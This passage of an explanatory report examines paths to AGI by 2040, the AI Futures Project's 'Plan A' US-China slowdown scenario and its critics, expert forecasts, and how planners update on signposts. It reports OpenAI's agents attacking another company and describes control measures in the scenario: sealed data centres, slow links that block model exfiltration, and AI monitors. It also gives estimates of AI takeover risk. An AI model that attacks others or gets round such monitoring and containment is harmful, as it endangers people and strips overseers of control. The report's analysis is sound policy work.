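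The number of robots would have to double about every seven months to match the workforce by 2040. If robots worked day and night, each would count for about four people, so two fewer doublings would be needed and each could take about eight and a half months. Every mine, power station and chip factory in the supply chain would have to grow fast enough to support this.

### What 2040 would require

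Growth above 20 percent a year by 2040 would require several conditions to be met together. AI would have to do nearly all cognitive work, including research, by the early 2030s, to leave time for construction. It would also have to be cheap enough to run in enormous numbers. Robots would have to follow within a few years, because automating desk work alone would not raise growth enough. If half of all tasks were physical and still needed people, the calculation used above for ten tasks would cap the gain from automation at fourfold. Spread over 14 years, that is growth of about 10 percent a year. Better tools for physical work would raise the cap, but someone would have to build them. Finally, machines would have to reproduce their value in about two years, and no mineral, permit or protected profession could delay the rest.

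Each condition is possible, and no law of physics rules out meeting them all. But 14 years is a short time to meet so many in sequence, and the ones that involve construction leave the least room for delay.

Superintelligence by 2040 requires much less. It needs AGI by the early or middle 2030s, and then either self-improvement that does not stall or enough cheap copies working well together. Most of that could happen inside existing data centres, so the world could have superintelligence in 2040 while its economy still grows at roughly the usual 3 or 4 percent.

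Both outcomes also depend on governments and companies allowing them. Among the obstacles that Genewein and colleagues list, deliberate slowdown is the only one people could choose to impose. Chalmers also counted it as an obstacle in 2010.

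## Scenarios in which governments slow development on purpose

A deliberate slowdown, unlike one caused by a chip shortage, lasts only as long as governments want it. Assuming one is therefore different in kind from the assumptions behind the limited, expensive and explosive paths. Researchers can project the price of chips from decades of data, but they have no similar trend for predicting whether an American president will sign an agreement with China or whether the next president will keep it.

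A government that expects AI to improve itself out of control is more likely to intervene, and that intervention may then make the forecast wrong. If AI had already stalled, hardly anyone would make sacrifices to slow it further, so the assumption that governments slow development on purpose matters mainly in scenarios where development would otherwise be explosive.

### Recommendations in the form of a story

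An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, whether or not it is desirable. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its plateau scenario, in which AI settles into narrow uses, so that governments could test policies against it. A recommended scenario starts from a desired result and sets out the decisions that would lead to it.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a plan that includes an agreement between the United States and China. Its six authors do not expect governments to follow the plan, but they do predict what would happen if governments did, including enormous economic growth.

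The authors chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals fail when somebody tries to write a detailed account of how they succeed. Writing one exposes unanswered questions, such as who would inspect the data centres, but it cannot show that governments would agree, because the authors decide what the governments do. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that their rule was to have America make only good choices while every other country acts as it plausibly would.

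### Plan A from 2027 to 2040

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's guide written with help from AI, collects the scenario's dates and the estimates in its supplements. If nobody intervenes, AI takes over programming in early 2030 and makes research on AI software five times as fast as today. By the end of that year AI outperforms the top human experts, and superintelligence follows in early 2031. The year 2030 comes from the scenario's lead author, Thomas Larsen, who when the work began gave roughly even odds of such an outcome by then.

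In the story, Congress passes a weak transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 election. In 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown. China accepts because its leaders also fear unrest and uncontrollable AI, and because they are losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

The first year's measures are crude but easy to check. Chip factories and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops. Companies may keep running existing models in data centres equipped with devices that would detect new training. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

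Training resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- **Time:** the countries slow down whenever they are not confident that the next step is safe.
- **Transparency:** companies publish nearly all their AI research, while customers' use of AI stays private.
- **Diffusion:** dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- **Reversibility:** progress comes mainly from larger training runs, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published algorithm.

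From 2030 to 2035, AI improves under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. It reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, about five years later than in the race, and the countries stop raising the ceiling. Because the countries do not yet trust these systems, they keep them in sealed data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies monitor them for suspicious behaviour.

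The expert-level systems then spend several years on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. By 2040 the countries trust the systems enough to give them final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making ordinary policy. People can no longer shut everything down if they want to, and the careful development of superintelligence begins.

### A slowdown with unprecedented growth

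Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the scenario, American output grows by about 50 percent in 2032. AI and robots do about 20 percent of all work by value that year and about 85 percent in 2035. The share of people with jobs falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038.

Fees on computing power and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $45,000 per American adult in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. With some 270 million adults, that is about $270 trillion a year, two and a half times world output in 2025. People elsewhere receive an average of $9,000.

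A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70 percent a year on average. In the growth path modelled on Aschenbrenner's essay, the world economy is only 36 times as large in 2040 as in 2025. So although the plan slows the growth of AI's abilities, it would give a pension system or a grid operator no more time to adapt than most explosive scenarios do.

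### How the authors expect it could fail

Alexander thinks the largest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement collapses. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university could train dangerous AI on its own hardware, inspectors could no longer find everyone doing it. He concludes that the countries have to get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

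The authors also compare Plan A with the United States' other options. One author, Eli Lifland, estimated the chances of avoiding an AI takeover, assuming that the country attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five authors.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72 percent | 3 to 15 percent |
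| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the longer lead on safety | 50 percent | 8 to 15 percent |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies to gain some time | 45 percent | 8 to 25 percent |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | 40 percent | 10 to 20 percent |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25 percent | 25 to 50 percent |

Lifland gives Plan A a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future if the country tries it. Multiplying that by the chance that the country does try it gives a probability of roughly 1 to 6 percent that the plan is adopted and turns out very well. He has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The five authors disagree widely about the race, with Kokotajlo giving it a 10 percent chance of avoiding a takeover and Ryan Greenblatt 55 percent. All five give Plan A at least a 70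 percent chance, so even the most optimistic about the race sees a clear gain.

They are less sure about Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development, and think it might be better than Plan A. They object that a halt would probably collapse within about a decade, and that researchers would learn little about alignment in the meantime without stronger AI to study. But Plan A's agreement has to last about that long too, from 2029 to 2040, and their case for it depends on safety research improving faster than the danger from a collapse grows.

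Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives a reason to doubt this. The agreement holds back software while the stock of chips keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. If the agreement broke down in 2033, companies could start a software explosion with 100 times the chips. In the simplest model, a first doubling that would have taken four months would take little more than a day. The time needed for experiments would slow this down, but the world would still have much less time to react than if it had never signed the agreement.

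The proposed solution is to make the new chips easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, each country would destroy its own centres before the other could seize them. The destruction would have to be nearly complete. After 100-fold growth, destroying 95 percent of the new chips would still leave about six times the original stock. After 10,000-fold growth, it would leave about 500 times.

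### Whether the scenario is a wish or a forecast

The project paid a consultant to criticise drafts, then asked the consultant to publish the remaining objections. The consultant calls the scenario an optimistic forecast. Readers cannot tell whether the authors want a given event, tolerate it or include it because anything better seemed unrealistic. The scenario goes from treating alignment as a science in 2038 to handing over power in 2040, far too fast for most citizens to understand what they are consenting to. The consultant advised the authors to remove every date after the agreement.

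The authors do label some of their compromises, such as the small dividend outside America, which they call a concession to political reality. Alexander adds that the intelligence explosion soon after the 2040 handover is there for the sake of the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if AI systems need that long to be sure. This suggests that the consultant is right about the dates. Alexander would easily give up the year in the title, even though it is the part most people will remember.

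### The economic objection

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, argues that the scenario's economics are a reason to distrust all of it. He adapts a courtroom rule that lets a jury disregard everything a witness says after one lie, and argues that readers may likewise treat the whole scenario as absurd if a key premise is absurd. His main example is the year of 50 percent growth, which Hamamoto also reports. Pethokoukis thinks even 50 percent over five years, or about 8 percent a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country.

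His doubts about the number are reasonable. In Korinek and Suh's formula for an economy that no longer needs workers, growth of 50 percent a year requires machines to produce about 1.14 times their own value annually, more than twice what the economists assumed. People also still do most of the work in 2032. If AI took over a fifth of all tasks and the tasks were poor substitutes for each other, output could rise by at most 56 percent, and nearly all of that rise happens in a single year in the scenario. If AI took over 85 percent of tasks, the limit would be about 44-fold, so growth in the later years depends more on how quickly anyone can build robots and factories.

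The courtroom rule is less convincing, because inspectors can count chips whether the economy grows by 3 percent or by 50, but the dividend does depend on growth. If AI took most jobs and output rose by only 8 percent a year, the government could not pay anywhere near $1 million per adult, and voters might turn against the agreement. The authors say they are uncertain about the figures and confident only that AI will transform the economy.

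### Hidden chips and national motives

Tracking chips is more practical than tracking software because only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company supplies the machines those factories need. But even a hidden 1 percent of the world's computing power would be a lot. In the scenario, 0.001 percent equals about 2,800 H100 chips, so 1 percent equals about 2.8 million, or three quarters of the capacity planned for Meta's Hyperion site. Together, those chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about six days.

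Chips scattered across many hiding places would work together less well. A secret project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to the plan's calculations. It might need less time, because the plan's transparency would let it read every published algorithm. The estimate also holds only if most of AI's progress comes from larger training runs, which researchers still dispute.

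In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman considers the bargaining harder than the inspections. China would gain access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

In return, the plan gives the United States 35 percent of the world's computing power and robots, China 20 percent, and all other countries the rest. An American government might accept equal algorithms if it kept nearly twice China's capacity, but China would have to accept a lasting disadvantage in chips. The paper argues at length that China would sign, but assumes that the United States would.

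A commenter on the announcement asks why a president who feared superintelligence would leave it to private companies when the Defense Production Act might allow a takeover. In Plan B, the president does something similar by merging the leading laboratories into one project, but no reason is given why a president with that power would prefer Plan A.

The consultant also thinks the authors focus too much on the rivalry with China. The American and Chinese governments may come to fear AI's effect on their power at home more than they fear each other, and a treaty would be sturdier if each country already had its own rules. The authors moved towards this view within a month. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August, suggests that it may be better to start with American regulation and extend it to other countries later.

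### What companies and governments did in 2026

According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

Some companies then paused parts of their own work. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a broader pause in September. OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to resume. By November, Epoch AI was already testing a model called GPT-6.2 Astra.

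In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on pace across the industry, and international cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators and that OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI has also argued that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide how fast AI develops.

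The US government has declined to slow development. The Associated Press reports the president's position at the end of September in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). That week he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but not the pace of development. A few days earlier, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026). The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

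| Early condition in Plan A | Situation in autumn 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies accept limits on their pace | Some call for limits and have paused work, but none is bound | Partly |
| Washington proposes a slowdown | The president opposes one | No |
| The two governments discuss dangerous AI | They have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | Yes |
| Both countries declare their chips and admit inspectors | Neither has agreed to this | No |
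| New training stops under mutual supervision | Companies have made short pauses that no other country verified | No |

None of this contradicts the scenario, in which the US government does nothing decisive until 2029. A more serious problem is that 2029 may be too late. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that he saw about a 50 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

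American rules could start sooner because they do not need China's consent. They would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to copy. The first proposed option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models. Another is to require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Kokotajlo says the leading companies now use around half of their computing power for AI research and development.

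The paper also considers a limit on risk that outside assessors would enforce. In its example, each of three companies may run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month, which makes the combined risk about 42 percent over a year and a half. The paper acknowledges that this is enormously high compared with the limits for aircraft, but presents it as an improvement on the 75 percent it assumes for a race.

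A fourth rule would let companies use AI for research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, such a model would be about 10 points behind the newest one. The rule would burden companies very little if AI progress stalled, because this gap would shrink, and would slow them down most if AI began to speed up its own development and the gap widened. People who doubt that an explosion is coming could therefore accept this rule more easily than a treaty with China.

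## How likely each path is and what would show which one is under way

Plan A includes five people's estimates of the chance that the United States tries it, which range from 3 to 15 percent. Few scenarios include such an estimate, and many scenario writers refuse to give one.

### Why many scenarios carry no probability

One reason is that AGI has no record of past cases from which to estimate probabilities, as insurers have for house fires. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the rate of progress, AI's growing part in AI research and unsettled politics all limit the use of historical analogies. A probability for one of its scenarios would mostly reflect somebody's opinion. Readers given probabilities may also prepare only for the most likely future and ignore an unlikely one that would do far more damage.

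Another problem is that a detailed story is less likely than its parts. If each of the six stages in *AI 2027* has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), the whole sequence has a 0.8^6, or 26 percent, chance of happening. Superintelligence is more likely than that because it could also come about in other ways. If it had a 30 percent chance of doing so whenever the sequence broke, its total chance would be 48 percent. Readers who saw only the 26 percent figure could mistake it for the chance of superintelligence.

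Planners have to divide up a budget even when no one gives them probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and $70 billion if it is rapid. A police force that treats these medians as averages and ignores anything in between should plan for losses of about $48 billion if it gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and $58 billion if it gives it a 50 percent chance. A force that plans for $52 billion is acting as if rapid progress had a 25 percent chance, even if it never names a probability.

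### What forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most detailed survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month, as well as superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and others a similar question about the pace of AI in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). AI Impacts and Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, ask for dates instead. The appliedAI Institute in Germany gives its own assessment in *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026).

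| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | Estimate | What follows for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | 69 economists, October 2025 to February 2026 | Pace of progress by 2030 | Slow 38.6 percent, moderate 47.4, rapid 14.0 | Nothing directly |
| Karger and colleagues | 38 superforecasters, same survey | Pace of progress by 2030 | Slow 45.0 percent, moderate 42.4, rapid 12.6 | Nothing directly |
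| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, April and May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80 percent before 2100; if so, 25 percent by 2039 and 50 percent by 2050 | About 20 percent by 2039 |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 percent by 2042 | Probably a little below even |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | Above even |
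| appliedAI Institute | Its own staff, August 2026 | Pace over the next 36 months | Plateau 5 percent, continued pace 50, accelerated pace 45 | Nothing directly |

The 20 percent is 80 percent multiplied by 25 percent, and it is approximate because the two figures are medians of separate answers. The remaining 80 percent covers much more than the limited path, since it includes futures in which AGI exists but most panelists dispute that it does.

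The forecasts use different definitions of AGI, which affects their estimates. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks. This is much more demanding than the working definition that Negele and colleagues use, under which the panel's probability for 2039 would be higher. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covers physical work and includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with 2,778 respondents, kept nearly the same questions. On Metaculus, the question about the first general system has a robotics requirement, while a separate question about "weakly general AI" had a median of August 2028.

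Oddly, AI researchers give nearly even odds that machines will do *every* task by 2040, while LEAP's experts give about a one in five chance for just desk work. The gap may be partly because LEAP requires a commercial product and the agreement of other experts. But the forecasts also come from different people, and nobody has surveyed the same group on both questions.

Price conditions make the expensive path almost impossible to see in survey results. A system that cost three times as much as human labour would count as AGI for LEAP, which allows up to five times, but would fail AI Impacts' test. Karger and colleagues count an ability only if AI is as cheap and as reliable as people are today, so a highly capable but very expensive system in 2030 would push their respondents towards "slow" or "moderate". None of these surveys gives a probability for the expensive path. The simplest way to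 get one would be to ask the same people for two dates, one with the price condition and one without.

*Introducing LEAP* first reported a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) at the end of 2030. An answer of 23 percent for rapid progress could come from a respondent who is certain that it will be a minority view, chosen by 23 of 100 panelists, or from one who sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will choose it. The Institute corrected the wording of its summary.

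In the slow scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey, AI in 2030 can write literature reviews like a capable doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Respondents had to pick the closest of three scenarios, so a complete stall in 2027 would also count as "slow". The economists' 38.6 percent for this scenario therefore includes the possibility of a stall, but it is not a forecast that AI will stop improving.

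The appliedAI Institute's 5 percent is its estimate of the chance that AI stalls by 2029. Progress could still stall in 2031, or continue steadily and fall short of general ability in 2040. The Institute's 45 percent for an accelerated pace requires only compounding gains that make very powerful systems possible, not an explosion. Under this projection, it lists the timelines of three heads of AI companies and a former head of Google, who are not a neutral sample.

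The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's forecast dates have moved slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. On that forecast, the conditions for an explosion could exist more than a decade before 2040. Whether one would follow depends on the returns to research.

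In LEAP, experts forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. They gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, leaving about 30 percent for lower levels. Level 10 is the closest match to the explosive path. Levels 8 and 9 could result from any of the three paths, since a limited technology can still change society as much as electricity did.

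Experts disagree widely around these averages. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the middle half of AI specialists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17 and 60 percent. A planner can reasonably conclude that the chance of AGI by 2040 is between one in five and a little better than even. Neither its arrival nor its absence by then is settled, and the range is far too wide to optimise a budget around.

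### Multiplying the steps to transformative AGI

Some forecasters split the question into steps and estimate each one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale. They list ten things that must happen and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

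| Step, by 2043 | Estimate | Later events that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60 percent | Agents now work for days without help, but they still lack research judgement |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40 percent | Models still do not learn on the job |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16 percent | The cost of a fixed test score has fallen about 5- to 13-fold a year |
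| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60 percent | Manufacturers shipped an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with one to four hours of battery life |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46 percent | AI investment is close to $1 trillion a year |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70 percent | The US government opposes a slowdown |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90 percent | OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked another company |
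| War does not stop it | 70 percent | Sales of AI chips have kept growing |
| A pandemic does not stop it | 90 percent | The same |
| A depression does not stop it | 95 percent | The same |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4 percent. They admit that any method which does this is almost bound to produce a low number. The same method could also make failure look unlikely. Someone could list five things that must all go wrong for AI to fall short, give each a 60 percent chance, and conclude that the chance of failure is only 8 percent.

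Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. People easily get this wrong when the steps are correlated. Suppose that each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of success if the world is favourable to AI and a 20 percent chance if it is unfavourable, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each step considered alone has a 55 percent chance, and multiplying ten such figures gives 0.25 percent. The true chance that all ten succeed is 17 percent, nearly 70 times as high, because each success makes it more likely that the world is favourable. A careful forecaster would raise the estimate after each success and reach almost 90 percent by the last step.

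Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this correlation. They assume that a world on track for AGI builds chip factories and power stations much faster than today, but also faces more regulation and a higher risk of war, because governments that see their power threatened may attack. Correlation can therefore lower the result as well as raise it, which critics of such calculations tend to forget.

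Their defence is least convincing for the running cost. By that step, AGI that learns faster than people already exists and could search for cheaper methods, yet they put the probability at only 16 percent. They assume the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Takahashi's figure of 10^16. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that today's hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, so his figure would close most of the gap. They do allow for an error of this size in either direction, which is why they did not go below 16 percent.

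The fall in the cost of given abilities since 2023 is a good reason to raise that estimate, and progress in agents is a weaker reason to raise the first two. Generous estimates of 90, 80 and 80 percent for the first three steps would give a result of 6 percent, or 10 percent without the step for robots, which desk work does not need. So the low result depends on the strict definition as well as the software estimates. The essay's figures give a 24 percent chance that the first two steps succeed, and a world that stopped there could have AGI that was too expensive for most work. The essay is therefore better evidence against cheap, universal automation by 2040 than against AGI.

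### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. At 65 percent, the 32 months between the scenario's publication and its date for superintelligence would become 49, moving that date from December 2027 to about May 2029. However, they were grading their own predictions, and one average of many different measures is a crude basis for a new date.

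A few months later they revised their forecasts in the other direction. The AI Futures Project reported in its first-quarter update that AI agents had improved at programming faster than it expected. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person three years. He cut the task length to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Outsiders will find his forecasts harder to grade if both the date and the requirement can change.

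Expert panels have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that a panel made in late 2025 about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

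A reader's comment makes the miss look smaller. The programming set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five of them. The best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two that no earlier model had. The forecast was still wrong, but the set is too small to measure by how much.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons may also prove too low. In April 2026 the best system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow from three hours to eight in about ten months, by early 2027. The experts evidently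 expected the trend to slow sharply, and it should be clear within a year or so whether they were right.

Experts who underestimate AI's test scores do not necessarily underestimate its effect on the economy, and forecasts about products have often been too optimistic. Allyn-Feuer recalls that in 2016 several large car companies promised highly automated cars by 2021, and he correctly predicted that rare situations would delay them. Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecasts have been resolved, so nobody knows whose probability estimates to trust.

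### Signposts that separate the paths

Without a reliable forecast, a planner can decide in advance which developments would change the plan. A development is a useful signpost if it is much more likely on one path than on another. The table lists what to expect on each path in the early 2030s.

| Signpost | Limited path | Expensive path | Explosive path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per completed task | Low for what AI can do, but AI cannot finish many tasks at any price | Above human pay for hard work, and still high years after AI first manages it | Falls severalfold a year, and faster as AI finds savings |
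| Research pace attributable to AI | Rises and then levels off | Rises where a company can afford enough computing | Keeps doubling without more chips or staff |
| Reliability on long tasks | Stays poor on unfamiliar work, even at great expense | High for buyers who pay for long reasoning and checks | High on projects of many months, soon at little cost |
| Investment | Levels off or falls because revenue disappoints | Stays high while chip rents and waiting lists grow | Rises with AI revenue until factories and power limit it |
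| Adoption | Wide, but people finish the work | Concentrated in large firms, states and the best-paid work | Starts inside AI companies, then spreads quickly unless rules prevent it |

Cost per completed task is the best of these for recognising the expensive path, provided the figure includes checking and failed attempts. An agency could choose 50 real tasks from its own work, keep them secret, and record each year what it costs to get them done to the usual standard. The first price of a new ability is weak evidence, because new abilities have usually been expensive at first. A price that had barely fallen after three years would depart from the usual pattern and suggest that the expensive path is under way.

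The pace of research is the most important sign of the explosive path. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes three stages, based on its interviews. AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of projects under human direction, and finally carries out whole research cycles alone. The first two stages could occur on any path. Even the third would not prove that an explosion had begun, because progress could slow while AI was doing all the research. A government would also need to know whether algorithms were improving faster than before on the same chips.

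Forecasters can attach probabilities to such a signpost before anyone observes it. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. With estimates like these, people could agree in advance on what a later test result would imply. Sarma and colleagues suggest two simpler triggers for rethinking long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI systems largely automating more than half of AI research.

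AI's reliability will probably change gradually enough to give some warning. Mertens and colleagues distinguish "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks, from "rising tides", in which it improves steadily across many. They find mostly rising tides. On text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in spring 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. They counted work as successful if its quality was minimally sufficient, so an office that needs near-perfect work would need a stricter measure.

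Investment is a poor guide to AI's ability. Negele and colleagues point out that AGI could still arrive soon even if a financial bubble burst, much as the internet changed society after the dotcom crash. The number of data centres is at least an early sign of how much computing power there will be. LEAP's median expert expects the largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024.

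Adoption figures often fit every path. The appliedAI Institute cites a Deloitte survey in which 67 percent of companies had moved at least one AI agent project from trial to regular use, up from 23 percent in 2024. That rise would be unsurprising whether AI was about to stall or take off. Regulation can also distort the figures. LEAP's experts see a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would mean fewer people used the best systems, without making the technology less capable.

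Thresholds based on a single public test go out of date quickly. The appliedAI Institute's scheme treats it as a sign of the plateau if scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, stay below 50 percent, but the best score it lists is already 84.6 percent. AI could still plateau, but this test can no longer show it. The scheme also expects agents to score above 95 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, if progress accelerates, but a high score might now reflect only memorization. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has abandoned the benchmark's main version after an audit found faulty checks in most of the problems it examined and signs that models had seen some problems in training.

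Single model releases are just as misleading. GPT-5 disappointed many commentators, and some declared that AI progress was stalling, but Negele and colleagues find that the model was on trend on several widely used tests. A trend over a year or more is a safer guide. But Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews will be too slow if AI starts to improve very quickly. A sensible compromise is to collect the figures every month and agree beforehand how large a change would justify an early review.

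### Updating on one observation

Anyone can calculate how much a signpost changes the probability of each path. Suppose a ministry starts with 40 percent for the limited path, 35 percent for the expensive path and 25 percent for the explosive path. These figures are invented, and they leave out the case in which AI becomes general and cheap at an ordinary pace. The signpost is that by 2031 the original researchers accept at least half of the papers that AI agents write on unpublished research questions. The ministry's advisers put the chance of this at 0.1 on the limited path, 0.4 on the expensive path and 0.7 on the explosive path.

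If it happens, the ministry multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance and divides by the total.

| Path | Before | Chance of the observation | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 40 percent | 0.1 | 0.040 | 11 percent |
| Expensive | 35 percent | 0.4 | 0.140 | 39 percent |
| Explosive | 25 percent | 0.7 | 0.175 | 49 percent |
| Total | 100 percent | | 0.355 | 100 percent, apart from rounding |

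The limited path goes from most likely to least likely, but it remains possible. The probability of the expensive path hardly changes, because the observation is only slightly more likely on that path (0.4) than overall (0.355). To tell the expensive path from the explosive one, the ministry would have to look at what the papers cost.

If the agents have not passed by the end of 2031, that is also evidence. The chance of failure is 0.9 on the limited path, 0.6 on the expensive path and 0.3 on the explosive path, so the same calculation gives the three paths probabilities of 56, 33 and 12 percent. People tend to skip this step because a test that nobody passes doesn't make the news.

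Counting the same evidence twice does more harm. Suppose a second laboratory reports success a month later with a similar system and similar questions. If the ministry treated the second result as independent evidence and applied the same three numbers again, the probability of the limited path would fall to 2 percent and that of the explosive path would rise to 67 percent. But after the first result, the second would be likely on every path, so it should change the probabilities very little.

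## How a policy is tested against several scenarios

A ministry that has put rough probabilities on the three scenarios still has to work out how each of its policies would perform in each one. Planners call this a policy stress test, or wind-tunnelling. They usually want a robust policy, which performs acceptably in every scenario even if it is the best in none. Sixteen people can run such a test in an afternoon, and a computer can test a policy against thousands of possible futures.

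### A test in an afternoon

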